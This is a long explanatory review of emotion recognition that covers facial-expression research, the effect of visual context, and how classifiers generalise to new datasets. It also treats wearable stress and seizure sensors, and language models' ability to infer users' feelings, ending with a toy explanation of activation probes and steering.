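Smiles are also an unreliable sign of what a person feels. The Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks as well as the lips, is supposed to be the sincere one. But in two field studies of judo fighters who had just won their matches, only 8 of 55 winners in the first and 25 of 119 in the second smiled this way. Interacting with the audience predicted the smile better than the winners' reported happiness did, and all eight in the first study smiled during a social interaction. Children learn early to smile without being pleased. In another experiment that Barrett and colleagues describe, preschoolers unwrapped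 a beautifully packaged gift, found something like broken sunglasses, and still smiled and thanked the adult. *More What Duchenne Smiles Do, Less What They Express*, a comment in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, found no single study that unambiguously supports treating the Duchenne smile purely as a sign of felt pleasure.

*Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021), the final version of the meta-analysis, found a slightly weaker link. The average co-occurrence was 0.13 for full expressions only and 0.23 with partial ones included. The intensity of the emotion and that of the expression had a correlation of 0.30. The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise. These results agree with the 2019 review but do not independently confirm it, because the review used earlier versions of the same analysis.

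A published reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), draws the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. It points out that the association is up to 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the pooled effects reported in social and personality psychology. Both sides describe the figures correctly. With a correlation of 0.30, differences in one quantity account for 0.30², or 9%, of the differences in the other. That is a respectable finding about people in general but a poor basis for telling what a particular employee feels.

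The reply's complaint about exclusions is more damaging. Durán and Fernández-Dols excluded from their main analyses any studies that compared each person with themselves at different moments, and they did not count amusement as happiness. An earlier review of laboratory experiments, *Coherence between Emotion and Facial Expression* (2013), found high coherence between amusement and smiling in several studies, but only low to moderate coherence for other positive emotions. So software that infers amusement from smiles probably has better support than the averages suggest. The same review found that surprised and disgusted people made the traditional expressions in only a minority of cases.

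The low figures may also partly reflect studies that failed to produce the emotion they were testing. If a film clip did not really frighten anyone, the absence of fearful faces is not evidence against the theory. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that every available measure of an emotion rests partly on human judgement. Companies that sell emotion recognition face the same problem, because they have no better way to check their own answers.

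### What Ekman and Cowen measured

Researchers in Ekman's tradition say the expected expression is sometimes missing because people hide or exaggerate what they feel, and because each culture has "display rules" about who may show what to whom. On this view, each emotion has a typical expression, which other processes modify. Barrett and colleagues reply that expressions vary too much for this to explain, and that smiling can be a genuine part of being angry in some situations.

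Much of the classic evidence is about whether people agree on what posed faces mean, not whether faces show what people feel. In one of Ekman's studies, members of the Fore, a remote community in Papua New Guinea, heard short stories and showed the face they would make. Ekman then played recordings of nine of the Fore to 34 American students, who chose from six emotion words. The students picked the intended word for 73% of the happy faces, 68% of the sad ones, 51% of the angry ones and 46% of the disgusted ones. They did no better than chance on surprise (27%) and fear (18%).

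People agree more easily when they choose from a short list. A viewer who must match a scowl to one of six emotion words can't answer "confused" or "in pain", and will most likely pick "angry". Researchers showed Trobriand Islanders photographs that Ekman had taken among the Fore, who also live in Papua New Guinea. The islanders gave the expected answers no more often than chance, whether they chose their own words or picked from nine. They read the wide-eyed "fear" face as a threat.

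People's expressions are also clearer when they pose than when they react. *Facial Expressions of Basic Emotions in Japanese Laypeople* compared participants who copied photographs of expressions with the same participants acting out scenarios. The copied faces showed the intended emotions clearly, but the acted scenarios did so only for happiness and surprise. Professional actors are not much more consistent. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* examined photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios that covered 13 emotion categories. Only fear, happiness and surprise had moderately reliable and specific facial expressions. Actors may avoid the obvious expression on purpose, so the study is better evidence of how varied convincing expressions can be than of how people behave in everyday life.

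The best evidence on the other side comes from a study by Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and colleagues, which appeared in print in 2021 and did not use posed faces. They used neural networks to count how often 16 types of facial expression occurred in thousands of contexts, such as weddings and sporting competitions, in six million videos from 144 countries. Each type was associated with its own set of contexts, and about 70% of this pattern held across 12 regions of the world. *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Bownds, 2020) reproduces the study's abstract.

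This does not contradict the low figures for scowling, because Cowen and colleagues measured whether expressions are more common in some situations than in others, not whether most people in a given situation make the same face. They also did not ask anyone in the videos how they felt. Suppose, as an invented example, that people smile in 30% of videos of fireworks and 10% of other videos. Across millions of videos, that difference would be easy to detect, and it could be the same in every region. Yet most people watching fireworks would not be smiling, and a smile alone would be weak evidence that someone was watching them.

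The two sides do disagree about the explanation. A pattern that is 70% the same around the world is hard to explain if each culture invents its own expressions. It fits the idea that people everywhere inherit similar tendencies to move their faces in similar situations. But people who post videos online have watched many of the same films and programmes, and may have learned some of their expressions there.

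A later study by Cowen's group, *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, did ask participants what they felt. The researchers collected 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 evocative videos from people in North America, Europe and Japan. Software looked for a face at each second of a recording, estimated its movements and averaged the results. The average expression for a video predicted the average reported feeling very well, but individuals varied a great deal, partly because they felt different things.

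Averages can work well when individual predictions fail. The study had about 21 reactions per video. Suppose that the video accounts for only 10% of the variation in how much people smile, and that personal differences account for the other 90%. Averaging 21 people leaves the 10% intact and shrinks the 90% to 90/21, or about 4.3%. The video then accounts for 10 / 14.3, or 70%, of the variation in the averages. (This assumes that the personal differences are unrelated to each other.)

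That makes some uses of facial coding much more defensible than others. An advertiser testing which of two adverts amuses audiences more can average over hundreds of consenting viewers, as Affectiva's customers do, but an interviewer trying to tell whether a candidate is nervous has only one person to measure.

Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, trace much of the confusion to researchers treating three questions as one: what faces people make, how accurately viewers infer what someone feels, and how viewers respond to a face regardless of what the person feels. A study of posed faces, however large, can answer only the last of these. Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, had 5,833 people in six countries imitate faces from natural photographs and rate what each expression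 meant in terms of 48 emotions and mental states. A neural network extracted 28 dimensions of meaning from the resulting 423,193 expressions. These dimensions are far richer than six basic emotions, but they describe what people take faces to mean. Cowen and several of his co-authors work at Hume AI, a company that builds emotion models, and its customers may easily mistake these dimensions for a record of what people feel.

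In *The emotion–facial expression link*, Tcherkassof and Dupré (2020) compared the feelings people reported with those that human viewers and an automatic classifier inferred from their spontaneous facial expressions. Both the viewers and the classifier did poorly.

The positions have moved closer. In Keltner, Cordaro and colleagues' *Debate*, two defenders of basic emotions accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression, and also look for signals in voice, touch, gaze and posture. A forum post, *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, makes a good case that each is right to reject the view they attribute to the other, and that they disagree much less than they think. The remaining dispute about origins hardly matters to people who build or buy emotion recognition, because no serious participant now claims that software can reliably tell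 what a person feels from their face alone.

### What the scene adds

*Context Reconsidered* discusses Barrett's best-known example, a photograph of the tennis player Serena Williams just after she beat her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open. Her mouth is wide open and her eyes are shut. In a close-up she appears to be in agony or terror, but with the rest of the photograph in view, the same face looks triumphant.

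Experiments show that context changes how people interpret a face. When researchers paired standard faces with stories, participants called a scowling face "determined" or "puzzled", a wide-eyed one "hopeful" and a gasping one "pained", depending on the story. People who rated photographs of actors also changed their answers when they read the scenario behind each picture.

Steward, Mewton and colleagues, in *Interactions between faces and visual context in emotion perception*, pooled 1,020 effect sizes from 37 articles with 3,198 participants. Bodies and scenes changed how people labelled faces, and faces changed how people labelled bodies and scenes. The average shift in each direction was more than 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large for psychology. The shift was larger when the face and the context suggested different emotions. Once Steward and colleagues adjusted for such mismatches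 and for how clearly each signal showed its emotion, the face had no more influence than body posture.

Viewers don't always use the context, though. Barrett and colleagues describe an experiment in which adults and children saw combinations such as a scowling face on a body holding a soiled nappy. Children aged 4, 8 and 12 looked back and forth between face and body, but adults looked only at the face, and the body did not affect their judgement. Adults may have little reason to look beyond a clear, exaggerated scowl, which would fit the finding about clarity.

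These experiments show that software that sees only a cropped face will often disagree with people who see the whole scene. Because the experiments all measure what viewers think, they don't show that those people are right, although nobody doubts it in Williams's case.

Engineers can give a system the scene as well as the face, and multimodal language models make this easy. But the system may then rely too much on the scene. If most of the people labelled "sad" in the training data are at funerals, it can score well by recognising funerals, but it will mislabel a mourner who feels relieved. Barrett and colleagues suggest the more laborious solution of recording many signals from the same person in many situations and learning what that person's movements mean. This resembles Picard's original proposal for a computer that learns one owner's moods, and it requires recording a person's life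 in great detail.

### Test scores, and what happens on new data

Accuracy figures for facial systems often measure how well software matches human coders in identifying action units. Coders need weeks of training, and even experts reach agreement of only about 0.80 with each other on individual units. Barrett and colleagues report that the best software matched human coders about 99% of the time when it was trained and tested on pictures from the same database, taken in ideal conditions. On a different database, also made in ideal conditions, it matched them about 90% of the time. In a 2017 competition that used photographs from everyday life, accuracy fell below 83% and F1 below 0.65. Software has improved since then, but these results suggest that accuracy depends on the pictures used, since the task was the same each time and only the pictures changed.

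Accuracy overstates how well a system works when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose a movement occurs in 100 of 1,000 pictures, and the software finds 65 of them and wrongly reports it in 35 others. It is right about 930 pictures, so its accuracy is 93%. Its F1 score, which leaves out the pictures correctly marked as having no movement, is only 0.65.

Recent results for emotion recognition depend heavily on the recordings and labels. In the two 2026 speech studies, Giordano and colleagues' seven-category probes did much better on acted Italian clips when the listeners agreed, and El-Tawil and colleagues' audio model predicted observers' ratings of arousal in unscripted English only moderately well. For video, Shou and colleagues report that multimodal language models can now outperform conventional systems without training on large labelled datasets. This removes much of the work of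 building a system, but developers still need labels to test it.

Several things change at once when a system is used on a new dataset, most obviously the recordings themselves. A model may have learned to associate anger with a particular microphone or a few speakers in one dataset, and those associations are useless on others. Testing will not reveal this problem if the same people appear in both the training and test recordings.

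According to Prégent, the people in the older image collections were mostly making deliberate, typical expressions, and many had been told to pretend. A model trained on such faces has had few examples of the half-smiles and blank stares common in ordinary video. Newer datasets use spontaneous footage, which should narrow this gap.

The mix of emotions also differs between the dataset and real use. Emozionalmente has seven equal categories, so a model trained on it learns from data in which one clip in seven is angry. It will raise many false alarms in a call centre where only one clip in fifty is angry. If it catches 90% of angry clips and mislabels 5% of the others as angry, 75% of its alarms are correct on the balanced dataset, but only about 27% are correct in the call centre.

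Finally, a score can fall sharply when the new labels come from a different source, even if the recordings stay the same. This happened to El-Tawil and colleagues' score for arousal when they switched to the speakers' own ratings. More varied training data would help with differences in microphones and lighting, but it would not prevent that drop if the speakers' arousal was barely audible.

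## What can wearable sensors tell about a person's emotional state?

Wristbands and chest straps can measure sweating and pulse, which are harder to fake than a facial expression or tone of voice because few people can stop themselves sweating or slow their pulse at will. These signals reflect the activity of the autonomic nervous system, which controls the heart, sweat glands and other organs without conscious effort. Its sympathetic branch prepares the body for action, and its parasympathetic branch slows the body down at rest. Strong feelings shift the balance between the two, but climbing stairs, drinking coffee and being in a hot room also shift it.

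### Sweat

Electrodermal activity is the change in the skin's electrical conductance that sweat glands produce. A sensor passes a small current between two electrodes and measures how easily it flows, in microsiemens. The best places to measure are the palms and soles, where, as *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* explains, sympathetic activity makes the glands produce more sweat. Only sympathetic nerves reach the sweat glands, according to *Can peripheral psychophysiological markers predict response to exposure-based cognitive behavioral therapy*, so the signal is a fairly pure measure of sympathetic activity.

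The skin conductance signal has a slow part, the overall level, which drifts over minutes, and a fast part, made up of brief rises that typically come 1 to 5 seconds after a stimulus. *Short-Term Detection of Dynamic Stress Levels in Exergaming with Wearables* gives 0.05 microsiemens as the usual minimum for counting a rise. For example, if someone's level is 4 microsiemens when a door slams, it might climb to 4.3 two seconds later and then sink back. Software separates the two parts, counts the rises, and measures their size and duration.

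A rise in skin conductance shows that something aroused the person, but not whether they liked it. Picard gives the example of Jodie, a young autistic woman who wore a wristband on an evening when her talk at a retreat started half an hour late. Her conductance fell while she paced. It rose when a friend told her to stop and she made repetitive movements instead, peaked during her talk, and stayed high afterwards while she dealt with faulty audio-visual equipment. The recording convinced the friend that pacing helped her, as she had already told him. But the curve would look much the same whether Jodie was terrified or delighted during the talk.

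### Heartbeat

Both branches of the autonomic nervous system act on the heart. Sympathetic nerves speed it up, and the vagus nerve, which belongs to the parasympathetic branch, slows it down. The vagus works fast enough to change the gap between one beat and the next, so a calm person's heart does not beat at perfectly even intervals. Heart-rate variability is the general name for measures of this unevenness.

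The most common measure for short recordings is RMSSD, the root mean square of successive differences. *A focus on the assessment of the autonomic function* links it to the influence of the vagus. With N intervals between beats, RR₁ to RR_N, the formula in *The effectiveness of time domain and nonlinear heart rate variability metrics* is

RMSSD = √[ Σ (RR_k − RR_k+1)² / (N − 1) ]

For four intervals of 800, 810, 790 and 805 milliseconds, the successive differences are 10, 20 and 15 milliseconds, ignoring signs. Their squares are 100, 400 and 225, which add up to 725. Dividing by 3 gives about 241.7, and the square root is about 15.5 milliseconds. In practice the recording has to be longer, though 30 seconds can be enough.

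Under stress the vagus usually has less influence and RMSSD falls, which is why many watches treat low variability as a sign of stress. The measure is very sensitive to errors. If the sensor misses the beat between the last two intervals, it records 800, 810 and 1,595 milliseconds, and RMSSD jumps from 15.5 to 555. Good software discards implausible intervals like this one, but if the wearer moves a lot, there may be little data left to analyse.

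### From one person to fifteen

Picard's group began by studying one of its own researchers, Jennifer Healey. In *Toward Machine Emotional Intelligence* (2001), Picard, Vyzas and Healey tried to recognise eight states from four signals: jaw-muscle tension, pulse, skin conductance and breathing. The states were those on Clynes's list, with platonic and romantic love in place of love and sex. Each day Healey sat still and tried to feel each state for three to five minutes, using mental images or, for joy, the memory of Beethoven's "Ode to Joy". She collected 20 complete sessions in 32 days.

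The best method identified the state correctly 81% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. This was impressive for its time, but every session went through the emotions in the same order, so any steady drift in the signals over the half hour would have helped the classifier. Simpler methods applied to the same recordings distinguished high-arousal from low-arousal states about 84% of the time, but pleasant from unpleasant states only about 65% of the time.

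Picard and colleagues also found that sensor readings for different emotions on the same day were more alike than readings for the same emotion on different days. A program trained to recognize anger from Monday's readings could therefore easily mistake calm for anger on Tuesday. The researchers improved their results by adding features that corrected for the day, but a product would need a way to make that correction for every wearer every day.

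In a later experiment outside the laboratory, described in *Detecting Stress During Real-World Driving Tasks Using Physiological Sensors*, Healey and Picard (2005) had people drive a set route of over 20 miles around Boston. The drivers wore sensors on the chest, shoulder, left hand and left foot, and an observer sat in the back. Each drive began and ended with 15 minutes of rest in a garage, with the driver's eyes closed. In between, the drivers travelled on a quiet stretch of highway and a busy main street with cyclists and jaywalkers. Healey and Picard expected low stress at rest, medium stress on the highway and high stress in the city, and the drivers reported the same pattern in questionnaires.

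The study used 112 five-minute segments from 24 drives, and its program assigned all but three to the right stress level, an accuracy of over 97%. It never confused rest with driving, but that was easy, since sitting in a garage with closed eyes differs from steering a car in many ways besides stress. Telling highway from city driving, where the program made two errors on the highway and one in the city, is a better test because the person was driving in both conditions, though city driving also involves more turning and braking.

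The researchers then looked at 16 of the drives second by second. Two people watched the videos and counted visible signs of stress or its causes, such as stops, turns and changes of gaze. On average, skin conductance followed this count most closely, ahead of the heart measures, but the match was poor on a few drives. Needing the toilet made one driver agitated during the second rest period. That period would have counted as "low stress" in the first analysis, which took its labels from the situation.

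WESAD, a public dataset, became a common test for later systems. *Introducing WESAD, a Multimodal Dataset for Wearable Stress and Affect Detection* (Schmidt, Reiss and colleagues, 2018) describes recordings of 15 graduate students, 12 of them men, who wore a chest strap and an Empatica wristband. The students read magazines for 20 minutes and watched eleven funny clips. They also gave a five-minute speech about their strengths and weaknesses to three people posing as human resources specialists, and then counted down from 2,023 in steps of 17, starting again after every mistake.

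The best program distinguished stress from everything else 93% of the time with the chest sensors and 88% with the wristband. Always answering "not stressed" would have scored 70%. Breathing was the most useful single signal from the chest. But Schmidt and colleagues point out that the students were talking during the stress task, so the program may have partly learned to detect speech.

Amusement was much harder to recognise. When the program had to distinguish it from both stress and the neutral state, it recognised only about 35% of amused moments and classified more than half as neutral. (The published table appears to have its axes swapped, because only this reading matches the stated share of each state.) The students reported only slightly more arousal during the clips (3.0) than with the magazines (2.5), compared with 6.8 after the speech, so sensors that mainly track arousal had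 little difference to detect.

### Known people and new people

Healey and Picard tested their program on one segment at a time and trained it on the other 111. Three of their drivers had completed the route seven times each, so the training data usually included other segments from the same driver, and often from the same drive. Schmidt and colleagues tested on one person at a time and trained on everyone else, which better indicates how well a system will work for a new customer.

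Skin conductance varies widely between people. Suppose Ann's ranges from 2 to 6 microsiemens and Ben's from 8 to 20. A reading of 5 is high for Ann, at 75% of her range, while 11 is low for Ben, at 25% of his. A program trained on data from both people can learn their ranges. For someone new, it first needs a calibration recording, as Healey and Picard used, which is useful only if that person's range stays the same.

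Splitting the data carelessly into training and test sets can inflate a score even more. Schmidt and colleagues calculated most features over 60-second windows, each starting a quarter of a second after the last, so neighbouring windows share 99.6% of their data. If a developer picks test windows at random, nearly every one has a near-duplicate in the training set. Researchers have reported accuracies above 99% on WESAD, and readers should check how the data were split before trusting such figures.

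Personal models can still be legitimate, because a watch that has learned its owner's patterns only has to work for that owner, much as Picard proposed in 1995. *Fusing Wearable Biosensors with Artificial Intelligence for Mental Health Monitoring* lists an experiment on 32 teachers where personalised models reached 94% with heart data and 100% with skin conductance. But each teacher supplied only three stress ratings over about two hours, for a lecture, an exam and a recovery period. A model could reach 100% by distinguishing the three sessions, which might not help it detect the teacher's stress the following week.

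*Big team science reveals promises and limitations of machine learning efforts* (Coles, Perz and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition with more modest laboratory results. Twelve research teams received the same recordings of 30 people in Germany. As these people watched videos meant to amuse, frighten, bore or relax them, they moved a joystick to show how pleasant and how activated they felt, each on a nine-point scale. The teams had to predict the joystick's position from heart, skin, breathing, temperature and muscle signals.

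All 12 teams beat random guessing, but that is a low bar. A better baseline uses no sensor data and always predicts the average rating from the training data. Seven teams beat it when predicting for new people, but only three did when predicting responses to a different video meant to evoke the same emotion. The organisers then replaced the real signals with random noise in three promising models. Predictions nearly always got worse, so the models had learned something from the body, but the real signals improved predictions by at most 0.33 points.

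In these results, one team's model did better on new people than on later moments from people in its training data, while another team's showed the opposite pattern. Emotional states are usually harder to predict for new people, but they can be just as hard to predict for a familiar person in an unfamiliar situation.

### Outside the laboratory

Schmidt and colleagues asked their students to avoid caffeine and tobacco for an hour before the experiment and strenuous exercise all day. People who buy a watch don't follow these restrictions, and a double espresso or a run for the bus can raise the pulse as much as an argument.

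Watchmakers avoid mistaking exercise for stress partly by not scoring stress during it. Garmin's watches turn heart-rate variability into a stress score from 0 to 100 every three minutes, but the algorithm gives no score while the wearer is active, according to *Factors Associated with Wearable-Derived Physiological Stress Indicators Among Clinical Nurses*. This prevents many false alarms, but a nurse who spends the worst hour of a shift hurrying between beds may have no stress score for that hour.

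Heat is a particular problem when skin conductance is used to detect emotion. Sweating is one of the body's first responses to warmth and often begins before the person feels uncomfortable, according to *Wearable Sensing for Personal Thermal Comfort in the Built Environment*. Sweating caused by an overheated train can therefore look like anxiety. The wrist is also a poorer place to measure than the palm, though a wristband leaves the hands free. *The temporal dynamics of dissociation* notes that some studies found only a moderate correlation between wrist and palm measurements, but that wristbands can still follow changes in one person's arousal.

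Labels are also scarcer in daily life. Coles and colleagues had about 25,000 joystick readings from each person. In daily life, researchers usually send questions to people's phones, and five questions a day for two weeks produce at most 70 answers. Each answer has to label a stretch of the recording. The dissociation study, for instance, pairs each answer with the five minutes before it. If the person had a fright 20 minutes before answering and has since calmed down, that fright has no label. The recordings also have gaps. In the 14-day study *Real-Time Stress Experiences and Physiological and Psychological Responses Among LGBTQ+ Young Adults*, participants had to charge a Garmin band each night, wear it fairly tightly, and keep Bluetooth and an app running on their phones.

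*Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools*, a review of stress measurement in students, includes two studies that compared Garmin's stress score with what people reported. Van der Mee and colleagues found that the score was associated with positive moods of high or moderate intensity, but not with highly aroused negative moods, which are closer to what most people mean by stress. Rosenbach and colleagues found that heart rate alone had the strongest association with self-reported stress, while Garmin's score had only marginal predictive value. If the score mainly reflects arousal, a student who is happily busy may get the same warning as one who is panicking. The phone questions may also have missed the worst moments, since people in a crisis tend not to fill in surveys.

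Other researchers are looking for slower changes. *Association between heart rate variability metrics from a smartwatch and self-reported depression* compares four weeks of heart data with symptoms of depression and anxiety. *Identifying Burnout in Pediatric Clinicians Using Wearable Biometric Data* uses daily summaries of heart-rate variability, sleep, stress, steps and distance walked. Slow conditions suit wearables better in one respect, because a single coffee or hot train has little effect on a month of data. But the watch calculates its stress level from heart-rate variability, so the two are hardly separate evidence of burnout. Poor sleep among doctors may also reflect night shifts as much as burnout. *Toward burnout prevention with Bayesian mixed-effects regression analysis of longitudinal data*, which also relies on Garmin's scores, calls their algorithm a black box, so outsiders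 cannot easily tell whether a change in someone's score comes from the person or from a software update.

Consumer headsets that record electrical activity from the scalp have not solved these problems. *Fusing Wearable Biosensors* lists an experiment by Chen and Lee in which 30 people solved Sudoku puzzles in noisy, monitored or comforting surroundings while wearing one of these headsets and two heart sensors. The programs reached 95% to 99% accuracy, again with only three self-reports per person. Because the heart sensors contributed to the result, it does not show that the headset could detect stress by itself. The result also may not apply to activities such as walking down a street, because the participants were sitting down.

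### Why seizures are easier

The same kind of wristband works much better for detecting seizures. Picard has often told how a student borrowed two of her group's wristbands for his younger brother, who was autistic and could not speak. One band recorded such a large peak in skin conductance that she thought it was broken, but the boy had had a seizure. Her company Empatica later built a wristband that uses skin conductance and motion to detect convulsive seizures and alert a carer. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared it for this use in 2018.

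A convulsive seizure causes much larger physical changes than most emotions do. The body shakes rhythmically, which a motion sensor can detect, and skin conductance can surge. Seizures without convulsions are harder for a wristband to detect because they involve less movement.

Doctors can check whether a seizure happened without relying on the wristband or the patient's memory. In a hospital monitoring unit, cameras film the patient while electrodes on the scalp record brain activity, and neurologists mark when each seizure began and ended. They may disagree about a borderline case, but there is rarely much doubt about a full convulsion. Researchers can compare these times with the wristband's alarms and count how many seizures it detected and how many false alarms it gave per day.

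A family can use those two numbers to decide whether the device is worth having. Suppose a patient has one seizure a month, and the wristband catches 95% of seizures but gives a false alarm every five days. There would be about six false alarms a month, and only about one alarm in seven would be real. Many families would accept making a phone call after each false alarm, because a missed seizure can be fatal.

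Developers can't count the misses and false alarms of a watch meant to detect anxiety, because they have no agreed record of when the wearer was anxious. If the watch buzzes and the wearer says "I'm fine", either may be wrong, and no film or brain recording can settle which.

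## What do language models infer about the feelings of the person they talk to?

A language model in a text chat cannot see the person's face and usually has no sensor data, such as their pulse. But a message such as "my dog died this morning" gives the cause of a feeling, which a frown or a fast pulse does not, and people often name the feeling as well. Text is therefore sometimes better evidence of feelings than video. It provides almost no evidence when the writer is hiding their feelings or only asking for something like help with a spreadsheet.

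### From word lists to general models

The simplest way to find emotion in text is to look up each word in a list. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (Shu, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) describes the widely used NRC Emotion Lexicon, for which crowd workers decided whether each of 14,182 words goes with any of eight emotions and with positive or negative sentiment. A program adds up the entries for the words in a message. Anyone can check how it got its answer, but the method ignores how the words fit together. "I'm not happy" counts towards joy, and "I found his letters in the attic" probably counts towards nothing.

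Trained classifiers learn from whole labelled passages. A common source is GoEmotions, a set of 58,009 English Reddit comments that 82 raters labelled with 27 emotions or "neutral". A developer takes a network such as RoBERTa, which has already learned much about English by predicting hidden words, and trains it further on these comments. The network can then learn that "not happy" differs from "happy". But the comments average only 13 words, and the raters didn't know the people who wrote them.

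General language models are trained on so much text about people that they can name an emotion without any labelled examples. In this approach, called zero-shot use, the developer asks the model which emotion a message expresses. El-Tawil and colleagues tried it on the unscripted monologues in MuSE. One general model, gpt-oss-20B, predicted the speakers' own ratings of valence with a concordance of 0.34, about the same as text classifiers trained on labelled podcast clips. For arousal, it scored only 0.04. Zero-shot use avoids the work of labelling, but on this evidence its predictions aren't much closer to what the speaker felt.

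### Models that beat people on emotional-intelligence tests

Psychologists measure people's emotional intelligence with tests that have right and wrong answers. In December 2024 and January 2025, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro gave five of these tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek V3 (*Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, 2025). The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the original validation studies, many of whom were students.

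In one question, Alfonso's unpleasant supervisor leaves, and the test-taker must choose whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The intended answer is relief. Only two of the five tests involve identifying an emotion in this way. On those, the models scored 78% and 85%, while people scored 60% and 67%. The other three involve choosing how best to handle a feeling, for instance what to do when a colleague who has just been dismissed starts crying ten minutes before your meeting.

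The models may have seen some questions before, since the full lists for three of the five tests are online. That is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the models also averaged 86% on one of the other two tests, whose questions are under copyright. Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write new questions for all five tests. The new questions were about as difficult for 467 participants as the originals, and raters judged only 12% of the new scenarios to be very similar to an original one.

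So the models had a good grasp of how emotions usually work. But Alfonso is fictional, so the right answer comes from appraisal theory, which holds that relief follows when something unpleasant ends. A real Alfonso might be worried, because his supervisor was rude to him but had protected his job. An assistant that always predicts the typical reaction would get full marks on the test but be wrong about every user who reacts differently.

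The scenarios also contain the clues needed to answer. One test's scenarios describe bodily changes, urges and thoughts by design. For example, a woman at a concert has a fast heartbeat and wishes the moment could last forever. Users rarely supply this much detail, and may just write "ok thanks" and close the window.

Tests of whether models can infer beliefs have a similar weakness. In the best-known one, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 reached 93% on tasks of this kind, but it also cites work by Riemer and colleagues in which many open models failed after trivial changes to the task. Riemer and colleagues argue that most such tests measure whether a model can predict what someone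 will do from a stated belief, which doesn't show whether it can adapt to the person it is dealing with.

### Tests against people's own answers

Shu and colleagues collected 33,679 Reddit posts in which people had named a feeling, as in "I feel panicked". They removed the emotion words, had 14 models fill the gaps using the rest of the post, and compared the models' answers with the writers' own words.

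GPT-4o chose the writer's exact word 31% of the time. This measure is strict, counting "furious" as wrong if the writer put "angry", so the researchers also looked up each word's ten entries in the NRC lexicon (eight emotions, positive and negative) and counted how often all ten matched. GPT-4o scored 39% on this measure, or 44% when the prompt included four similar posts with the answers filled in. Giving it more of a post didn't improve its results, and most models did worse when told to think step by step. RoBERTa, a much smaller model but one built to fill gaps, did as well as GPT-4o on exact words.

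The best general models overused "anxious", "overwhelmed" and "grateful", where people more often wrote "scared", "tired" or "happy". They also predicted milder words than people used, such as "afraid" instead of "terrified". An assistant that did the same would tend to underestimate distress in the users who feel it most.

Three emotion researchers then looked at 213 posts for which GPT-4o and the writer had chosen clearly different words, without knowing which word was whose. By majority vote, they preferred GPT-4o's word in 97 posts and the writer's in 89. Shu and colleagues had not expected this result, which suggests that many of the model's "errors" were sensible readings. But the three researchers, like the model, saw only the post, so they were judging which word fitted the text. They agreed unanimously on only 36% of the posts.

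A similar caution applies to the finding that language models matched social media writers' own emotion labels better than human readers did. Li and colleagues also report precision (the share of an annotator's labels that the writer had also chosen) and recall (the share of the writer's labels that the annotator found). Precision was 0.38 for both the models and the readers most similar to the writers. The models outperformed these readers only in recall, at 0.50 against 0.29. They found more of the writers' emotions, but were no more likely to be right about each emotion they named. Precision may matter more than recall for an assistant that acts on each emotion it detects.

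*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test to ordinary use. Eleven American adults held 200 conversations with chatbots about assigned topics such as money, politics and friends. Participants could tag any moment when their mood shifted, using a standard list of 20 mood words, and they reviewed their tags afterwards. Eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, later predicted the tags turn by turn.

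On exact matches, the models' F1 scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.14. With partial credit for words of similar valence and arousal, they ranged from 0.23 to 0.28. The scores are low partly because of the task itself. Tagging was optional, so a model could lose points for predicting a real feeling that the person hadn't tagged. The list of tags also includes the near-synonyms "nervous" and "jittery" but not "sad".

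Stronger models were hardly better than weaker ones. Ten of the eleven had exact-match scores between 0.133 and 0.141, and the small Claude Haiku 4.5 came second on partial credit. If the models mainly lacked skill, the best ones should have scored clearly higher, as they do on most tests. More likely, the transcripts did not contain enough information to recover the tags.

The partial-credit score was 0.31 for participants without a mental health diagnosis and 0.20 for those with one, and the gap appeared in all 11 models. Only five participants had a diagnosis, so one or two unusual people could account for much of it. Still, the gap matters because people with depression or anxiety may be among those most likely to confide in a chatbot. The models also scored lower on conversations that left people in a lower mood (0.20) than on those that left them in a better one (0.29).

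Models' ability to name a person's feelings was largely separate from their ability to predict which reply that person would like. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best at predicting which of two replies a participant preferred, choosing correctly 65% of the time compared with 50% for guessing, but it was unremarkable at naming participants' emotions.

### Probes and steering

A model may detect a user's anger even when it replies calmly. In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, Zhang and Zhong (2025) found that Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answered only 18% of angry messages in an angry tone. Yet they could usually identify a message's emotion from the model's internal activity.

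A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, each layer of the network computes a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. A probe detects a concept in these numbers, and can be as simple as a single direction in the space of activations.

One way to find a direction is to subtract averages. Imagine a model with only three numbers per token. Over many sad stories they average (2, 5, 1), and over stories of all kinds they average (2, 3, 2). The difference, v = (0, 2, −1), is the direction for "sad". To score a new message with activations h, multiply the two lists entry by entry, add up the results and divide by the length of v:

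score = (h · v) / |v|

A message with activations (3, 4, 1) scores 7/√5, or about 3.1. One with (3, 1, 4) scores about −0.9, and the negative sign means its activations point away from "sad".

A probe shows that information is present, but the model may make no use of it. To find out, researchers use steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs:

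h′ = h + αv

With α = 1, the message that scored −0.9 becomes (3, 3, 3) and scores about 1.3. If the model's output then becomes sadder, the direction affects what it writes.

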